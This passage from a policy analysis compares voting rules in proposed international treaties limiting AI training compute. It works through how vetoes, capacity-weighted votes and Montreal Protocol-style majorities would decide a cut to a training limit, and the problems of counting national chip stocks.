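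Christoph says the weights balance the equality of states against their technological capacity, and proposes several other incentives for the major powers to join. They would chair important committees, get preferential access to shared computing and be able to sell systems that the organisation had certified as safe. The United States and China might jointly lead its work on verification. The Security Council would support enforcement against states, which would give its permanent members a veto at that stage, much as in the IAEA. A majority in the new organisation could forbid an American or Chinese project, but the country concerned could veto any punishment by the Security Council.

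### What most countries would get

| Proposal | Votes for most countries | Benefits | Pressure to join or comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | None | Greater security, supervised use of AI chips, exemptions for uses such as medicine | Loss of access to AI chips, possible sanctions, and attack as a last resort against work on superintelligence |
| If Anyone Builds It | One each in the conference that elects ten of the 15 Council members | Much the same, with voluntary funding for training and safe uses of AI | Much the same |
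| Forethought | None, or a very small share | Part of the profits, cheap access to models, trade in AI products, promises to respect sovereignty | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
| Christoph | 25 or 50 each, with additions for population in the second tier | Technology, training and development money | Fines, and limits on computing and hardware |

Forethought calls its founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by a single country. The reserved shares hardly change this. If 180 countries qualified, each would get less than 0.03 percent from the half that is split equally. A country with a sixth of these countries' combined population would get about 0.83 percent more from the half split by population, which would still leave it below the 1 percent of investment needed for a seat on the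 board. Members would also decide which outsiders were in good standing, so a country could lose its benefits without having a vote on the decision.

Scher and colleagues expect other governments to join once they understand the risk, and propose sanctions if persuasion and benefits fail. Members outside the Council could report suspicions and ask for inspections, and the Council could invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information. Only Council members would pay for the regular budget. But a hospital in Brazil that wanted to train a medical model above the limit would need an exemption from the technical body, and either superpower could veto it.

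Such countries might still be better off under an agreement than in an unrestrained race, particularly if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger. Their governments could accept the agreement for that reason and still deny that two states have the right to amend it for them. MIRI expects the United States and China to negotiate the limits first and others to join later, which would give those later members little chance to change the voting rule before they signed.

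The offers of access and money meet some of the demands of Pakistan and the Group of 77, but no plan gives recipients the kind of control that developing countries obtained over the Montreal Protocol's fund. Christoph's plan comes closest, because the Assembly approves the budget and its poorer members might control most of the votes. In the other plans, the states promising the benefits would keep the power to reduce them.

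## How each rule would decide a change to an AI training limit

An invented case makes it easier to compare the voting rules in these drafts with those of older organisations. Suppose 100 states, including the United States and China, belong to a treaty that bans developers from using more than 10^25 operations to train an AI model, and some of them propose cutting the limit to 10^24. The calculations below are the author's own, but the figures for national shares of computing power come from published estimates.

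Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the lower limit would forbid new models of that size. They also explain that members might need to cut a limit they had already agreed, because better algorithms and data make models more capable without more computing power, so a fixed limit becomes looser in effect. If efficiency tripled every year, 10^25 operations would achieve after two years what would have taken 9 × 10^25 at the start.

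### Two vetoes

The simplest rule requires only that the United States and China agree, as in MIRI's two-member council. Either can block the cut, even if the other and all 98 remaining states support it.

A veto preserves whatever would happen without a decision. A treaty can set that default in several ways, so a veto does not always help those who want to train larger models.

| What happens without a decision | Proposal | Effect of one veto |
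|---|---|---|
| Training up to 10^25 operations stays legal | Cut the limit to 10^24 | Developers can go on using up to 10^25 |
| Training above 10^25 stays illegal | Raise the limit to 10^26 | The ban stays |
| Any run above 10^24 is illegal unless the council approves it | Approve one run | The run cannot start |
| The limit expires after two years | Renew the limit | No limit remains |
| The limit falls to a third each year | Suspend the next cut | The cut goes ahead |

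Two governments could both demand a veto but disagree about what should happen to the training limit by default if a veto blocks a decision. A government that wants freedom to train would prefer that the limit expire, while one that fears its rival's models would prefer automatic cuts.

The MIRI draft uses both kinds of default. Above 10^22 operations, developers may use only training techniques on an approved list. A new technique stays banned until the treaty's technical body adds it, and either power can veto the addition. Training below 10^22 operations needs no approval, and either power can veto a change that would extend the controls to smaller runs.

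It is hard to say which power would oppose the cut to 10^24. The United States has more chips, so it would lose more from a cap on each training run, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. But an American government that expected China to catch up might want a cap, and a Chinese government that suspected the United States of training in secret might refuse one.

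With two vetoes, neither power can be outvoted, but neither can bind the other against its will. The other 98 states get only what both powers want. If the default permits training, deadlock is more likely than exit, because a power has little reason to leave a treaty whose decisions it can block. Automatic cuts make exit more likely, because a power that thought the cuts had gone too far would need its rival's consent to stop them. Without that consent, it could only comply, cheat or leave.

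### Votes by computing capacity

Now suppose votes are proportional to each country's AI computing capacity. The United States has 70% of the votes, China has 18%, and the other 98 states share the remaining 12%.

Under a simple majority, the United States decides alone. If a decision needs at least 85 votes, the United States and China can each block it, because the other members have only 30 votes without the United States and 82 without China. The 98 smaller states cannot block anything even if they vote together, because the two powers have 88 votes between them. Petróczy recalls that Luxembourg was in a similar position in the 1950s, when its vote in the European Community's council could not affect any result.

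A shift of four votes changes this. If China falls to 14 votes and the smaller states rise to 16, the United States and the smaller states have 86 votes together and can bind China. The United States and China have only 84, so they need one more vote from the smaller states. The smaller states can therefore block a change if they all vote against it, but the change passes if even a few of them, with one vote between them, side with the two powers.

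A threshold can give both powers a veto, and deny one to the smaller states as a group, only if the weaker power has more votes than all the smaller states combined. Any threshold above 82 and up to 88 does this with the original shares, but no threshold does after the shift. Raising the threshold above 86 would restore China's veto, but the smaller states would also keep theirs.

A simple majority would suit the United States and give China almost no reason to join. The 85 percent rule would protect both powers at first, but only the American veto would be secure, and China would know this when it negotiated.

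### What the latest estimates would do

Published estimates of national shares are less favourable to China. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have about 18 percent. The estimate dates from October 2026.

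With these shares, the United States could pass a decision alone at a simple majority and block any decision at 85 percent. China could block a decision only if the threshold were above 90 percent, because the other states would have 90 votes. The two powers together would have 82 votes, three fewer than they would need to pass a decision at 85 percent without other states.

Other ways of counting give China a different share. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts China at about 18 percent of AI chips by number, though its chips are less powerful on average. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) counts computing power by owner instead of location, and gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI put China at 15 percent in May 2025 by counting known AI clusters, which are groups of chips that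 work together. The Chinese engineer Wu Hequan gives China 21 percent and the United States 46 percent, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), but he seems to be counting all computing, not only AI chips.

| Measure | Source | United States | China | All others | Can China block alone at 85 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power obtained since 2022 | Epoch AI | 72 | About 10 | About 18 | No |
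| Number of AI chips | 何 | Not given | About 18 | Not given | Yes |
| Known AI clusters | Epoch AI | About 75 | 15 | About 10 | No, by the narrowest margin |
| AI chips by owner | Epoch AI | Over 70 | Just over 5 | Under 25 | No |
| All computing capacity | Li | 46 | 21 | 33 | Yes |

With Wu's figures, the United States would also lose control of simple majorities, because China and the smaller states would together have 54 votes. If votes were based on the number of clusters, the members other than China would have exactly 85 votes, so rounding could decide whether China had a veto. Measuring by electricity use might lead to the same problem, because Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11 percent on that measure and assumes about 15 percent by 2031.

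Some simpler measures would be worse. Negotiators could count data centres, of which the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But this would ignore their size. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia would count as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, although Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Negotiators could also count the computing power used to train leading models. Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it in one large database, so the other 98 states would have almost no votes.

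Governments would know how much voting weight each measure would give them before they chose one. They would probably choose the weights first and then a formula that produced them, as happened with the IMF's original quotas, except that China and the United States would each propose a formula.

### Chips that are hard to count

IMF members can check what each country has paid in, but China's computing capacity is harder to check. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because information about the country's infrastructure is scarce. Watching large sites would not solve the problem, because the more than 60 very large centres running or under construction in July 2026 amounted to only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

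Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the same ratio, the full range is about 1 to 7 percent of the world's stock. This six-point range is larger than the four-point shift that removed China's veto in the example.

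Official records can also conflict. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. A treaty that based countries' votes on their chips would need a rule for deciding which record to use.

If only declared chips counted toward a country's votes, governments could have a reason to declare more of them. China, for example, would gain votes by revealing its smuggled chips, but doing so could expose its suppliers to prosecution and would bring the chips under monitoring. A government that planned to break the training limit would probably give up the votes and keep its chips hidden.

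Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to give the technical body a register of all its clusters larger than 16 H100s, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors could check the register, so it would be a better basis for votes than outside estimates. But it would become available only after the treaty entered into force, so governments would have to decide whether to join before they knew how many votes they would have.

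Counting votes by location can also give a different result from counting them by ownership. If an American company builds a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and rents it to a Chinese developer, three governments have some claim to its votes. Counting by location favours the Emirates, which can inspect or shut down the site, while counting by ownership favours the United States. Counting by use would favour China, but use would be the hardest of the three to verify.

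### Votes as a reason to build

Weighted votes at the IMF reward members for supplying what the Fund needs. Petróczy cites a model by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries provide more money when their votes depend on it. Votes based on computing capacity would similarly reward members for acquiring chips, which is a problem for a treaty meant to slow AI development. The treaty would limit individual training runs, so members could still buy chips to run existing models. But a country with more chips could exceed the limit sooner if it left the treaty.

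In the original example, China holds 18 votes and a veto. If the United States raised its capacity by about 29 percent, from 70 units to 90, and nobody else built anything, China's share would fall to 15 percent and the others could outvote it. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an increase of 29 percent takes less than three months.

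China could also gain a veto by building more capacity. Starting from a 10 percent share, it would need about 59 percent more if no one else added any. Others would keep building, so it would need much more than that.

The United States can also influence the count by restricting sales of American chips to China, which would reduce China's votes without increasing American capacity. The IMF, by contrast, cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent. China would have good reason to ask for similar protection, or for an end to the export controls, before accepting votes based on chips.

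Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power, and argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in building it. If countries with more of this infrastructure also got more votes on training limits, governments would have another reason to build it quickly.

Negotiators could instead base the weights on computing capacity at a past date, much as the Montreal Protocol used 1986 consumption to decide when it would enter into force. Chips bought after that date would bring no votes. But the weights would soon be outdated. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the chips counted at the start would make up about 0.25 percent of the total after five years.

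### A majority of the leading AI states

A rule like the Montreal Protocol's would not require measuring each country's exact share. The cut would need the votes of two thirds of the 100 members, a majority of a group of leading AI states, and a majority of the rest. The rule's effect on the two powers depends on how many states are in the leading group.

| Leading AI states | Votes needed from this group | Can the group outvote both powers? | Allies in the group that one power needs to block | Allies that both powers need to block together |
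|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No | None | None |
| 6 | 4 | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 11 | Yes | 9 | 8 |

The table assumes that every state in the group votes. In a group of six, the two powers could not block the cut if only one other state abstained, because three votes to two would still be a majority of the votes cast.

With two leading states, both must agree, so each has a veto. With six, the other four can outvote the two powers if 63 of the remaining 94 members also support the cut. With 20, the votes of 11 leading states and 56 other members are enough. The rule protects the leading states as a group, so it protects a single power only if enough of the group agrees with it.

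Adding even a third member would end both vetoes, because two votes out of three make a majority. If that member were an American ally, it and the United States could outvote China. China would therefore care a great deal about who joined, and so would the United States if the candidate were close to China.

A numerical test for membership would not remove this problem. By Epoch AI's figures, the states other than the two powers together have about 18 percent of capacity. If members needed at least 4 percent each, at most four of these states would qualify, making a group of six with the two powers. If they needed 1 percent, at most 18 would qualify, making a group of 20. The real groups would probably be smaller because capacity is unevenly spread, but a small change to the threshold could still decide whether a power had a veto.

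If all 100 members vote and the leading group has fewer than 34 members, requiring a separate majority of the remaining states adds nothing, because any proposal with two thirds of the total already has that majority. The smaller states' protection comes from the two-thirds rule, which lets any 34 members block the cut.

The result would also depend on who votes, because UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) requires majorities of the parties in each group "present and voting". In a group of only the United States and China, the American vote alone would be a majority if China abstained or stayed away. A power that wanted to block the cut would have to attend and vote against it.

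Middle-ranking AI states would gain most from this rule. If the two powers disagree in a group of six, the one that wants the cut needs the support of three of the other four members, while the one that opposes it needs only two. A mass of small states could not outvote the powers, but either power could still lose to the other, and it would be likely to leave if it lost a vote on a limit it considered vital. On Epoch AI's figures, the treaty would still cover about 90 percent of AI computing capacity if China left, but only 28 percent if the United States did. The other members would therefore have more reason to give way to an American threat to leave than to a Chinese one.

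### A veto for each power and a majority of the rest

Negotiators could give each power a veto and also require a majority of the other 98 states, or 50 votes. The next table compares this rule with the others, using Epoch AI's shares for the weighted votes.

| Rule | Both powers and 20 others in favour | Both powers and 60 others in favour | One power and 80 others in favour | 90 others in favour, both powers against |
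|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of both powers | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Capacity votes, simple majority | Passes | Passes | Passes only if the power is the United States | Fails |
| Capacity votes, 85 percent | Passes if the 20 have 3 votes | Passes if the 60 have 3 votes | Passes only if the power is the United States and the 80 have 13 votes | Fails |
| Montreal-style rule, six leading states | Fails | Fails | Passes if three of the other four leading states agree | Passes if all of the other four leading states agree |
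| Veto for each power and a majority of the rest | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The combined rule adds a third way to block the cut, so deadlock is more likely than it would be with only the two vetoes. But the rule also prevents the two powers from changing the limit by themselves. If both wanted to raise it to 10^26 so their companies could keep competing, 49 of the other states could stop them. The same 49 could also refuse a cut until the powers offered money or access to AI, as India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until it included funding.

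This would partly meet demands for a wider say. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) calls for a system centred on the UN and for more inclusive representation. Requiring a majority of the other states would let them block a change, but they still could not restrain either power without its consent.

The two powers would lose little when they disagreed, because each could already block the other, but they would lose more when they agreed. If both wanted a higher limit and the other states refused, they might leave together. By Epoch AI's figures, the remaining members would then have only 18 percent of the computing capacity.

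### Emergency cuts

Vetoes are most dangerous when a limit suddenly proves too high. The MIRI draft lets an official lower the limit immediately, but the cut lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. An emergency cut to 10^24 operations would block a 10^25-operation training run for those 30 days. If the cut then lapsed, a developer with 16,000 H100s could finish the run in about a week.

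The default also affects who can end the cut. If both powers must agree to extend it, either can end it after 30 days by refusing. If both must agree to end it, either can keep it in force, and a power that was behind could do so to hold back the leader. As a compromise, a Montreal-style majority could extend the cut once, by 60 days, and any further extension would need both powers' approval. The treaty would also have to bar the official from issuing the same order again without new evidence.

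Each power would then risk being bound against its will for at most 90 days, though even that could be serious. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China secretly ignored an emergency cut, the United States could lose half of such a lead in 90 days. The other states would be protected sooner, but a power that did not trust the inspectors might leave as soon as an official ordered an emergency cut.

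### Reviewing the weights

Weighted votes would need regular review, because the stock of chips changes so fast. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of it would be new at each annual review. If reviews took place every five years, as the IMF once planned, almost all of it would be new. New supply has grown a little more slowly than the total stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even at that rate, five years between reviews would be far too long.

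Frequent reviews would keep votes closer to actual capacity, but governments would have a reason to add capacity before each count, and China might gain a veto one year and lose it the next. The treaty could limit how much any member's share of the votes changes at one review. With a limit of one percentage point, China would need six reviews to get from 10 percent to more than 15. The limit would weaken the incentive to build, but China would have to accept being outvoted for years before it gained a veto.

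Members could also keep the weights and change the threshold, which Petróczy considers easier. If China fell to 14 votes, a threshold of 87 would restore its veto, much as a higher threshold preserved the American veto at the IMF in the 1970s. But if members kept adjusting the threshold so that both powers could always block, this would be a more complicated way of giving each of them a veto.

Naming the two veto holders in the treaty would be simpler. Nobody would have to count chips to decide who could block a change, and neither power could gain votes by building more. But a fixed list can outlast the facts that justified it, as critics say of the Security Council. Each power could also veto any proposal to remove its veto.

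Negotiators could instead let the vetoes expire after, say, ten years unless both powers and a majority of the other 98 states renewed them. The vetoes would protect the two powers while the treaty was new, and the other states would have a set date at which to bargain for better terms, as Intelsat's smaller members did. The risk of exit would be greatest just before the vetoes expired, when a power that expected to lose its veto could threaten to leave.
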